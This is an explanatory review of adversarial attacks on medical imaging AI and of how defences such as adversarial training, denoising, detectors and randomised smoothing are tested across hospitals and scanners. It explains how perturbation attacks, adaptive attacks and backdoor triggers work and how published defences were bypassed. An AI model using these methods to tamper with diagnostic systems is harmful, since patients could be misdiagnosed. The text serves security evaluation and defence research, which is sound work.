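# Testing medical AI defences across hospitals and imaging equipment

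## What attacks and defences are at issue, and how is a defence usually tested?

In medical AI security, a defence is any measure meant to keep a system correct, or to raise an alarm, when someone tampers with its inputs or training data. These systems are mostly neural networks that take an X-ray, a CT scan or an ultrasound clip and return a diagnosis, a probability or an outline of the suspicious area. Researchers have known since 2013 how to make a network give the wrong answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice, and they have proposed many defences. Most tests of those defences use images from the same hospital or public dataset as the training images, which is a weakness because hospitals differ in their scanners, protocols and patients.

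### The path of one chest X-ray

The X-ray machine's detector records how much radiation passed through the patient, and the manufacturer's software turns the reading into a greyscale picture. The machine saves the picture as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, along with details such as the patient's identity and the exposure settings. The file then travels over the hospital network to an archive, which sends copies to the radiologist's workstation and the AI system. A short program usually shrinks the picture and rescales its grey values before the model processes it.

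An attacker with access to the network or the archive could change the pixels at any of these stages. Changing them later gives more exact control, because shrinking and rescaling can alter a pattern added at the X-ray machine. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, classes this as evasion, an attack that alters the input to a trained model without changing the model itself.

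Attackers can also poison the model's training data, which consists of thousands of older labelled X-rays, by adding images or changing labels. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger such as a small mark in the corner of the image. A backdoor attack requires access first to the training data and later to the scan that carries the trigger. Systems that accept text along with images are vulnerable to hidden instructions. A forged scan, with a tumour added or removed, may deceive the radiologist as well as the model. Poisoning, hidden instructions and forgery need their own defences, but most of the medical imaging literature is about evasion.

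### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original X-ray, y its correct label and f the model. The change δ has one number per pixel. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces and the attacker tries to increase. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, and the symbol ∞ means that this limit applies to each pixel separately. With ε = 4/255, no pixel may change by more than 4 steps on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Some tests instead limit the ℓ2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which lets an attacker make large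 changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

An attacker usually solves the problem using the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The most common test attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then brings the image back within the budget.

Dong and colleagues relay two explanations from general image research for why such small changes are enough. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly, so tiny changes to many thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the output. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns that predict the label in the training data but mean nothing to people, and that these patterns are easy to disturb.

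A limit on pixel changes is convenient for testing but doesn't cover every kind of attack. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) covers attacks that use an image-generating model and warns that defences built around pixel-level changes may be inadequate against them.

### How the defences work

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Ordinary training looks for parameters, written θ, that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside that loop:

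minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum in the formula is a search for the most damaging change to each training image within the budget. The outer minimum then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels even the damaged image correctly, and training alternates between the two steps. Because every round includes an attack, the method takes a lot of computation. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean accuracy (the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly) usually falls. Many versions therefore mix clean and attacked images. On chest X-rays, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* reports that protection increased with the share of attacked images in training, but even at 75%, the model's performance did not return to its level on clean images.

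Input denoising filters the image before it reaches the model and leaves the model unchanged. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) blurred each image lightly and then replaced every pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Their simulated attacker did not adapt to the defences. Denoising relies on the attacker's pattern being finer than the anatomy. This is a less safe assumption in medicine than elsewhere because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the region that decides a diagnosis may occupy only a few pixels, and a filter can remove it along with the tampering.

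Averaging over randomised copies relies on the attacker having tuned δ to one exact image. A small random rescaling or blur may make δ less effective. Dietrich and McShannon also tried this defence. They made five such copies of each ultrasound image, ran the model on each copy and averaged the outputs.

A detector sorts incoming images into attacked and untouched, without trying to correct the answer. It can be a second trained classifier or a fixed statistical check, and a hospital could send the images it flags to a human reader. One recent design, in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), adds random noise to radiology images and compares the resulting predictions to tell deliberate tampering from natural variation. Any detector can miss attacks and raise false alarms, and somebody has to choose the threshold that trades one error against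 the other. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

With all four of these methods, the most a tester can report is that particular attacks failed. Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, add random Gaussian noise of strength σ to the image many times over, run the classifier on each noisy copy and return the most frequent answer. Suppose the top answer comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Then no change to the image with an ℓ2 size below

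R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R comes to about 0.64; with 0.99 and 0.01 it rises to about 1.16. For a sense of scale, a radius of 1.0 would allow an attacker to move 100 pixels by 25 grey levels each. Nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from samples with cautious bounds, and the guarantee holds with very high probability instead of absolutely.

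More noise gives a larger certified radius but obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed model classified 67% of unattacked images correctly, and 49% of images were both correctly classified and certified up to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 0.50, it classified 57% of unattacked images correctly, with 37% certified at a radius of 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. The best setting for a radius of 3.0 was σ = 1.00, which gave 44% accuracy on unattacked images and only 12% certified.

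The certificate applies to one image at a time and concerns stability only. A smoothed model can be provably steady in a wrong diagnosis.

Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence against evasion that have proven resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification proves properties of a network mathematically but scales badly to large networks. Their list does not include denoising, simple averaging or detectors, but these are easy to add to a finished product, so they remain attractive to hospitals that buy their models and cannot retrain them.

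### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want to cause a misdiagnosis or make a fraudulent insurance claim, two goals that Dong and colleagues mention. The NIST taxonomy distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box attacks can still be practical. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it and use the altered images on the real target.

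Researchers disagree about how much the white-box case matters for hospitals. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023), consider it unrealistic that an outsider would have a particular hospital's model and data. That seems right for a model built in-house, but less so for a commercial product, where one leak could expose the model used by every customer. A better reason to run white-box tests is that they show the worst case, and a defence that survives it does not depend on secrecy.

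An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. If a hospital blurs every incoming image, an adaptive attacker computes a perturbation that still misleads the model after blurring. If the defence averages the model's outputs over random copies of an image, the attacker optimises the perturbation for many such copies at once. A test without adaptive attacks measures protection only against attackers who do not know about the defence.

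### From broken defences to standard tests

In the basic test of a defence, researchers take images that played no part in training and record the model's clean accuracy. They then attack every image within a fixed budget and record the robust accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 X-rays correctly, and 630 of those stay correct under attack. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 63%. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the conditional robust accuracy, the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, which here is 70%.

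A model's true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Testing with an attack gives only an upper bound (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), and a weak or badly tuned attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

Several early defences hid the gradient that the usual attacks follow, without making the model any more robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a published model whose outputs were so extreme that its gradient rounded to zero at nearly every pixel, so PGD failed. Dividing the outputs by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, made the same attack work. Tramèr and colleagues later used adaptive attacks to break 13 published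 defences, including some that their inventors had already tested adaptively.

Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. It runs the attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's prediction. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest attack.

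RobustBench turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard with fixed budgets, such as 8/255 for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes models that have zero gradients, use random steps or run an optimisation loop for each image, because standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness. A defence that averages over randomised copies would be excluded for its random steps, and a tester would have to build an adaptive attack by hand to assess it. Croce and colleagues also have AutoAttack flag results that look unreliable, and they invite outside adaptive attacks on the listed models. AutoAttack is still in use; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 validation images per model.

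Medical imaging researchers were slow to adopt these habits. Ghamizi and colleagues collected 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray models, published from 2018 to 2021. Only two considered strong defences, while five others used defences that were weak or had already been broken. Five papers went beyond the white-box case. Each of the 16 based its conclusions on a single chest X-ray dataset.

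The same group argues that a test designed for everyday photographs fits X-rays poorly. A benchmark photograph shows one main object, but a chest X-ray can show several diseases at once. Counting only right and wrong answers doesn't account for this, for radiologists' disagreement about some of the diseases, or for the fact that confusing two conditions with the same treatment does less harm than confusing two with different treatments.

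### Testing at another site

External validation is a well-established way to check a model's ordinary accuracy. Researchers run the finished model, with its settings unchanged, on data from patients at a site that contributed nothing to its development. A site is a hospital or imaging centre with its own equipment, protocols and patients. The sites that supplied data for building or tuning the model are called source hospitals, and the new site is called an unseen hospital. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. If patient data cannot leave the new site, researchers can send the model there and get back only the results, which is called federated evaluation.

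A good result in external validation does not show whether a model can withstand attacks. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained undefended models on several collections of pictures and tested them on a kind of picture held back from training. In one collection of everyday subjects, accuracy on unaltered pictures of the unseen kind was 80%, but it fell to 0.3% under AutoAttack with a budget of only 2/255.

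Testing a defence at an unseen hospital therefore means measuring robustness transfer, the extent to which protection measured at source hospitals persists at unseen ones. This requires more than external validation does. The tester needs both clean and robust accuracy at both kinds of site, because neither can be inferred from the other. The tester must also compute the attacks afresh on the new hospital's images, and a white-box test requires the model's parameters and considerable computing power wherever those images are. Because the difficulty of the test depends partly on the attack, the attack must be equally strong at every site. If it happens to run poorly on the new hospital's images, the defence will appear to have transferred well even if it did not. If the defence is a detector, its alarm threshold was tuned on source data, so the tester has to count false alarms on the new hospital's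 untouched scans to interpret the detection rate there.

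## What does a test at one hospital show, and what does it leave open?

Dietrich and McShannon's thyroid ultrasound study is a good test to examine in detail because they report all their numbers and are frank about its limits.

### One model, two attacks and three defences

Dietrich and McShannon trained a U-Net, a common network for medical images, to outline thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland at the front of the neck. The network marks each pixel as nodule or background. They used a public collection of 192 nodules from 167 patients, recorded at Stanford between April 2017 and May 2018. Each nodule has a short ultrasound clip on which radiologists drew the correct outline. They used 140 nodules for training, 21 for tuning and 31 for testing, and no patient appeared in more than one set.

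The test used the Dice score to compare the model's outlines with the radiologist's. The score is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If both outlines cover 1,000 pixels and share 760 of them, the score is 0.76. The model's average on untouched test images was also 0.76.

In both black-box attacks, the simulated attacker could submit up to 500 altered versions of one frame from each test clip, look at the outlines that came back and keep the most damaging version. The first attack adds noise around the edge of the nodule that resembles speckle, the natural grain of an ultrasound picture. The second, a frequency attack, separates the picture into coarse and fine patterns and disturbs the middle range, where much of the tissue texture lies. The speckle attack lowered the average Dice score from 0.76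 to 0.47, and the frequency attack lowered it to 0.65. The damage varied a lot between nodules, with the speckle attack lowering the score by only 0.04 for one and by 0.78 for another.

The speckle attack changed pixels by up to about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 69 grey levels out of 255. Many image classification tests allow changes of only 4 or 8 levels. The altered pictures still scored 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals, but no radiologist or sonographer looked at them, so it is unclear whether a person would have noticed the changes.

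All three defences work at inference, when the finished model processes an image, so none requires retraining. Two are the denoising filter and the averaging over five random copies described earlier. The third also averages over five copies, but it varies them in more ways and gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority.

| Defence | Dice under speckle attack | Share of loss recovered | Dice under frequency attack | Share of loss recovered |
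|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Denoising | 0.57 | 36% | 0.67 | 21% |
| Averaging over random copies | 0.55 | 29% | 0.67 | 17% |
| Weighted averaging | 0.55 | 28% | 0.66 | 8% |

The gains against the speckle attack were statistically significant and those against the frequency attack were not. On untouched images, no defence changed the Dice score by more than about 0.003.

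However, denoising had a side effect that the Dice score does not show. Under the frequency attack, it raised the share of the true nodule that the model found from 0.68 to 0.75, but lowered the share of the marked area that was nodule from 0.71 to 0.67. Dietrich and McShannon suggest that this trade-off may be worthwhile where missing part of a nodule is worse than marking too much. But denoising had much the same effect on unattacked images, where the first share rose from 0.76 to 0.81 and the second fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Some of the apparent recovery is therefore probably just the model drawing larger outlines.

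### How far the result reaches

The study covers only this U-Net and these Stanford images, on which simple processing undid roughly a third of the damage from a speckle attack designed without regard to that processing. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from denoising runs from 0.06 to 0.15, so the benefit is unlikely to be a fluke of the 31 test images.

The frequency result is much less clear. Dietrich and McShannon calculated that their test had less than a 5% chance (its statistical power) of detecting real gains as small as the ones they observed, and they call the result inconclusive. The attack lowered the Dice score by 0.11, and the confidence interval for the effect of averaging over random copies runs from −0.03 to +0.07. Averaging could therefore have done slight harm or recovered more than half the loss. Dietrich and McShannon also did not test directly whether the defences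 worked better against one attack than against the other, so that difference is only tentative.

These intervals reflect the uncertainty from testing only 31 nodules. More nodules from Stanford would narrow them, but they would still not include the variation between hospitals, which nobody can estimate from one hospital. Dietrich and McShannon warn that ultrasound texture depends on the manufacturer's processing, the probe and the settings. Both of their attacks exploit that texture, so the attacks and the defences may behave differently elsewhere. They don't state how many machines or makes produced the Stanford clips, so the variety of equipment within that hospital is also unknown. They also don't claim that the result holds for other organs or network architectures.

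The other large gap is that Dietrich and McShannon made each attacked image once, against the unprotected model, and then passed it through the defences. They consider this realistic for a hospital that installs a defence without the attacker's knowledge. That argument is weaker for a black-box attacker, who submits images and uses the outlines that come back to refine the attack. Once the hospital has installed a filter, those outlines come from the filtered system, so the attack will adjust to the filter even if the attacker doesn't know about it. The test fits an attacker who prepared the images on an unprotected copy of the model.

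The simulated attacker's search compared every attempt with the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker would not normally have. Dietrich and McShannon therefore describe the experiment as a stress test rather than a simulation of a real attack.

### A weak attack and a single site are separate flaws

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, even at the hospital where it is tested. Dietrich and McShannon also tried SimBA, a generic attack that changes one pixel at a time, with the same limit of 500 queries. It lowered the Dice score by only 0.01. A tester who used only SimBA might have concluded that the unprotected model hardly needed a defence.

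A defence that looks strong can also fail. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2024), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, found that an informed attacker could evade five advanced defences for medical images. In the preprint, *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022), they ran the original attacks and their own adaptive ones on the same datasets, so a change of hospital cannot explain the failures. They had to rebuild two of the five defences on different networks, so those two results are slightly less direct evidence about the original defences.

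A test at one hospital may correctly measure how well a defence works there but give the wrong estimate for another hospital. The defence might work better elsewhere if the images are easier to protect. Worse protection is more likely, though, because developers choose the filter strength, noise level or alarm threshold that works on the images they have.

In a hypothetical example, a defended model classifies 70% of X-rays correctly under a standard attack at its source hospital. An adaptive attack reduces this to 40% at the same hospital, and an equally strong one reduces it to 25% at an unseen hospital. A team that repeats the standard attack at ten hospitals will not find the 30-point drop caused by the adaptive attack. A team that runs the adaptive attack only at the source hospital will find that drop but miss the further 15-point drop at the unseen hospital. Adding more X-rays from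 the source hospital would make either team's estimates more precise but would not reveal the drop it missed.

The two flaws can also be linked, because an attack designed around the speckle in images from one manufacturer's machines may be weak on images from another's.

### Where recent papers got their data

Four other papers from 2025 and 2026 test defences for medical imaging models:

- *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* presents the noise-based detector described earlier.
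- Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026), in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*, combine adversarial training with random filters and noise inside the network.
- Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, apply adversarial training to a network that judges whether faint objects are visible in a CT scan. Physicists can use such a network to find out how far they can lower the radiation dose.
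- Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, try several defences on close-up photographs of skin lesions.

| Work | Data used to test the defence | Institutions | Scanners or cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietrich and McShannon | Ultrasound clips of 192 thyroid nodules, 31 of them for testing | 1 | Not stated |
| *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* | Three public datasets: children's chest X-rays, brain MRI, retinal photographs | Not stated | 3 cameras for the retinal photographs; otherwise not stated |
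| Dhar and colleagues | Six public datasets, out of 20 used for the undefended model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Balli and colleagues | 30,000 CT images of a plastic test object, no patients | 1 | 1, made by Siemens |
| Gerhart and Iyangar | One public collection of over 33,000 skin images | Not stated | Not stated |

A reader can count the institutions in only two of the five papers, and each of those two has just one. Five papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

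Balli and colleagues had the most controlled data, which came from one scanner at eight radiation doses and with two image reconstruction methods. They mixed these settings in the data and did not report keeping any out of training to test the model on an unfamiliar protocol. Adversarial training lowered the success rate of an optimisation-based attack on the visibility rating from 52% to 7%. They suggest that the training may also help with images from other scanners and protocols, but they did not test this.

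Even on the single scanner, the 7% calls for some caution. Balli and colleagues note that attacks on other networks can succeed almost every time, so a 52% success rate before any defence suggests that this attack was already weak against their model. A simpler one-step attack succeeded on about 60% of images even after adversarial training, using a larger perturbation that they still describe as imperceptible.

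Gerhart and Iyangar report that adversarial training reduced the success rate of evasion attacks by 58% and clean accuracy by 12%. They give too few details of the attacks for these percentages to be strong evidence of the training's effects.

### Why many datasets are not many sites

The noise-based detector was tested on nine models, made by training three kinds of network on each of three datasets. Each test used held-out images from the dataset that model was trained on. With one common noise level, the detector caught 94.8% of the successfully attacked images on average and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of the clean ones.

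The method's developers in effect ran a set of separate tests, each on familiar data. The results show that a developer can set up the method afresh for chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. But when a hospital buys a finished product, the vendor has already trained the model and set the noise level and alarm threshold using someone else's images. The best noise level was 0.05 for all three chest X-ray models but 0.02 or 0.03 for the retinal ones, and the developers advise choosing it for each model and problem. They chose it by comparing results on attacked images, which a hospital would not ordinarily have.

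The possible tests form a grid, with a row for each dataset used to build a model and a column for each dataset used to test it. Training a new model for each dataset fills only the diagonal, but the other cells are the ones that show whether robustness transfers. These three datasets can't fill those cells, because a network trained to find disease in retinas cannot diagnose pneumonia. Filling them requires images of the same kind, labelled for the same disease, from different hospitals.

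The attacks used to test the detector were also lenient. Each repeated attack stopped as soon as the model changed its answer, which leaves the image close to the boundary between two answers, where a little noise can change the answer back. The developers claim that nobody could craft an adaptive attack against their method, but they do not report trying one.

Dhar and colleagues tested their defended model on more varied data. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, it correctly classified 91% of chest X-rays in a tuberculosis dataset but only 44% of images in a dataset of abdominal CT slices. The datasets differed in body part, image type and number of possible answers (2 in the first, 11 in the second) as well as in source, so the gap can't be attributed to a difference between hospitals.

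Dhar and colleagues took their training and test images from within each dataset, in some cases using a split that came with it. Such a split might place another hospital's images in the test set, but they do not say whether any of theirs does. Their results therefore do not show how well the defence transfers to other hospitals.

The AutoAttack test was less strict than the attack's reputation suggests. On skin images, the defended model scored 78.6% under AutoAttack and 65.6% under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the harder of the two. This is probably because the researchers computed the AutoAttack images on a different network and then used them on the defended model, which usually weakens an attack.

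The number of datasets is also a poor guide to the number of hospitals. One public dataset can pool images from many centres. The liver CT collection used by Dhar and colleagues does this, though they did not report attacks on it. Different papers can also use the same images. The Dhar paper and the noise-based detector paper both list a brain MRI collection of 7,023 images and a chest X-ray collection of 5,856. The matching counts suggest that these are the same images. If so, the two papers provide less independent evidence than their lists of datasets imply.

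The brain MRI collection also shows how easily information about the source gets lost. Dhar and colleagues describe theirs as a combination of three earlier datasets, while the detector's developers describe theirs as collected under "consistent clinical conditions". If both describe the same collection, a split that ignores the source can put images from all three datasets into both training and testing, leaving no unfamiliar source in the test. A later researcher could hold one source back only if someone had recorded where each image came from.

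## How do hospitals and scanners differ, and how can that weaken a defence?

If two hospitals scan the same patient on the same day, the files will differ at almost every pixel. Both may be good for diagnosis, and a radiologist will hardly notice the differences. But a neural network and any defence attached to it work only from the pixel values.

### What changes the image

An ultrasound probe sends pulses of sound into the body and records the echoes with a row of small elements. Software combines the elements' signals into a picture (beamforming), and each manufacturer does this differently. High-frequency probes give fine detail and fine speckle but cannot reach deep tissue, so a thyroid probe and an abdominal probe produce different textures. Further processing smooths the speckle and adjusts the contrast, usually by methods the manufacturer keeps secret. Because of these differences,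 Dietrich and McShannon warn that their results may not hold on other machines.

In CT, a lower radiation dose makes the image grainier. Halving the dose raises this noise by about 40% with simple reconstruction methods. The reconstruction kernel, a filter that the scanner applies when it turns its measurements into slices, determines the texture of the noise. A sharp kernel keeps fine detail and fine grain, while a smooth one suppresses both. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026), which used chest CT from four hospitals, lists scanner hardware, kernels and protocols as reasons why a model trained at one site does poorly at others.

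MRI scanners differ in magnetic field strength, which is usually 1.5 or 3 tesla (T). A stronger field gives more signal relative to noise and changes the contrast between tissues. The sequence, a timed pattern of radio pulses and magnetic field changes, has an even larger effect. For example, fluid can be bright in one sequence and dark in another. Images with the same sequence name can also differ. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, point out that many combinations of settings, scanners and reconstruction methods can produce a "T1-weighted" image.

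X-ray machines process the detector's reading before anyone sees it, and a different software version alone can change the result. In *Automated quality control analysis for American College of Radiology (ACR) digital mammography*, pixel values differed significantly between test-object images from two Fujifilm mammography machines of the same model running different software versions. A routine software update could therefore cause a distribution shift at a hospital even without new equipment.

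To make microscope slides, laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with dyes. The thickness of the slice, the strength of the dye and the staining time all affect the colours. The slide scanner also affects the image's colour balance and sharpness.

File conversion can alter any of these images again. Software may reduce thousands of grey values to 256, discard fine detail through JPEG compression or shrink the image. Dietrich and McShannon shrank their ultrasound frames from 802 × 1054 pixels to 256 × 256, so a frame of another size or shape would have shrunk by a different factor.

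Hospitals also differ in their patients and labels, and the patient mix can greatly affect a score. In the study by Johnny and colleagues, the best model scored between 0.92 and 0.98 at three hospitals but only 0.489 at the fourth. The low score was due to the lack of COVID cases in the fourth hospital's validation set, not to its scanner. The score averages one value for COVID cases and one for other patients, so the highest possible score there was 0.5. A model that classifies 43 of the 45 patients correctly would score 0.489.

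Differences in labelling can mislead in a similar way. If one hospital takes its pneumonia labels from radiologists' reports and another from laboratory tests, the same answer to the same X-ray may count as correct at one and wrong at the other.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) sorts differences between sites into four types. Covariate shift is a change in the images, and label shift is a change in how common each disease is. Conditional shift means the same disease looks different, and concept shift means the same image gets a different label. A new hospital can differ in all four ways at once.

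### Models can recognise the machine

Networks learn differences between machines even when nobody intends them to. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied four photoacoustic scanners, which fire laser pulses into tissue and record the sound that the heated tissue gives off. The scanners were the same make and model but differed in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors.

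Bender and colleagues then trained networks to tell which of two machines had produced a patient's image. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image from one machine than to a random image from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The networks reached 1.0 even after the researchers corrected the visible artefacts. On patches only 3 mm wide, the networks still reached 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

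A model that can recognise which machine produced its data can also use the machine as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues trained models to detect peripheral artery disease on data in which the disease was more common on one machine. These models did well on test data with the same imbalance, but their AUC fell sharply when the imbalance weakened or reversed. When machine and disease coincided perfectly in training, the predictions depended on the machine alone. Models trained on balanced data performed steadily across the test sets.

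The patients came from two studies, so differences in the patients or in how staff held the probe may have helped the networks tell the machines apart. Avci and colleagues avoided differences between patients by using a "travelling heads" dataset, in which the same volunteers have their brains scanned at several sites. A classifier still identified the correct site for 79% of the scans. The figure fell to 42% after software made the scans look more alike.

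Differences between scanners also affect ordinary accuracy. *PANDA* (Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested an Alzheimer's classifier on brain MRI and found an AUC of 0.814 at 3 T but 0.695 at 1.5 T. The classifier wrongly labelled 14% of healthy people as having Alzheimer's at 3 T and 52% at 1.5 T, though only 37 healthy people in the test had a 1.5 T scan.

Apart from the effect of the weaker magnet, the model could have learned to treat signs of a 1.5 T scanner as signs of disease, because about 40% of the Alzheimer's patients in the whole collection had a 1.5 T scan, compared with 21% of the healthy people. A different network had lower error rates on the same healthy people, 9% at 3 T and 33% at 1.5 T, so the damage also depends on the model.

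In another Alzheimer's test, Avci and colleagues trained a classifier on scans from Siemens machines and tested it on scans from GE machines. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients and on healthy people, was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

None of these experiments involved an attack. Few researchers have tested defences at unseen hospitals, so most explanations of how such differences could weaken a defence are inferences from how that defence works.

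### Adversarial training and the distance to the boundary

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each answer, and the border between two regions is called a decision boundary. An attack succeeds if it can push the image across. The simplest two-answer classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant, and gives one answer if the total s is positive and the other if it is negative. For this model, the distance to the boundary is

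d = |s| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Here d is the smallest change per pixel that can flip the answer when the attacker may alter every pixel. The attack succeeds if the budget ε is larger than d. Deep networks have no such simple formula for d, but the attack's success still depends on whether ε is larger than d.

Adversarial training is meant to keep the model's decision boundary more than ε away from the training images, but it doesn't ensure the same margin for images that look different. Suppose an X-ray from the source hospital lies 6 grey levels from the boundary, so an attack limited to 4 levels fails. At another hospital, the same patient's X-ray has slightly lower contrast and lies only 3 levels from the boundary. The model still classifies the unaltered X-ray correctly, so clean accuracy doesn't change, but the same attack now succeeds.

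A new scanner may also shift every image in the same direction relative to the model's decision boundary. If it makes every patient look slightly more diseased to the model, healthy images move closer to the boundary and diseased ones move further away. An attacker would then find it easier to fake a disease and harder to hide one. Bhat and colleagues found many false positives at 1.5 T, which fits this pattern, although they did not attack the model.

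*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) gives some support from general image research, with experiments that changed how images looked but kept their meaning. Clean accuracy stayed stable with ordinary training, but robust accuracy varied with adversarial training. The researchers trained a new model for each version of the data, so they did not test whether robustness transfers from one version to another. The results do suggest that a hospital could retrain a defended model on its own images and still not reach the robust accuracy reported elsewhere.

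### Do robust features survive a change of scanner?

There is also an argument that adversarial training should help at a new hospital. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes robust features, which still point to the right answer after a small adversarial change, from the nonrobust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which predict the label but are easy to disturb. If a change of scanner also disturbs nonrobust features easily, a model that ignores them should cope better.

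Mouton and colleagues first checked that medical images contain useful nonrobust features. They trained an ordinary network on each of five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. For each training image, they then picked a wrong label at random, altered the image by up to 4/255 so that the network predicted that label, and relabelled the image to match. To a specialist, the new images would look ordinary but wrongly labelled. A second network trained on them could learn only from the altered nonrobust patterns, yet it did well on unaltered test images with their true labels. On tissue slides, its balanced accuracy was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing.

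They then used adversarial training to discourage networks from relying on such patterns. They tested the networks on the original images and on versions with artificial noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other corruptions.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy, ordinary training | Balanced accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
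| Retinal OCT scans, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal OCT scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered scores on the original images in these two datasets by 10 to 12 points and raised scores on the corrupted ones by 21 to 33 points. It gave the best results on corrupted images in four of the five datasets. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, which consists of chest X-rays. Much of the medical literature on attacks uses this kind of image.

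These results are for ordinary accuracy. Mouton and colleagues also tested the models with AutoAttack. The adversarially trained models kept a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, while the others fell to almost zero. But they don't report attacking the corrupted images, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training still protects a model when the images are corrupted. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, too small to hold much of the fine texture in which scanners differ. Mouton and colleagues say that tests on independently sourced data are still needed, and that training the ordinary models on similar corruptions might narrow the gap.

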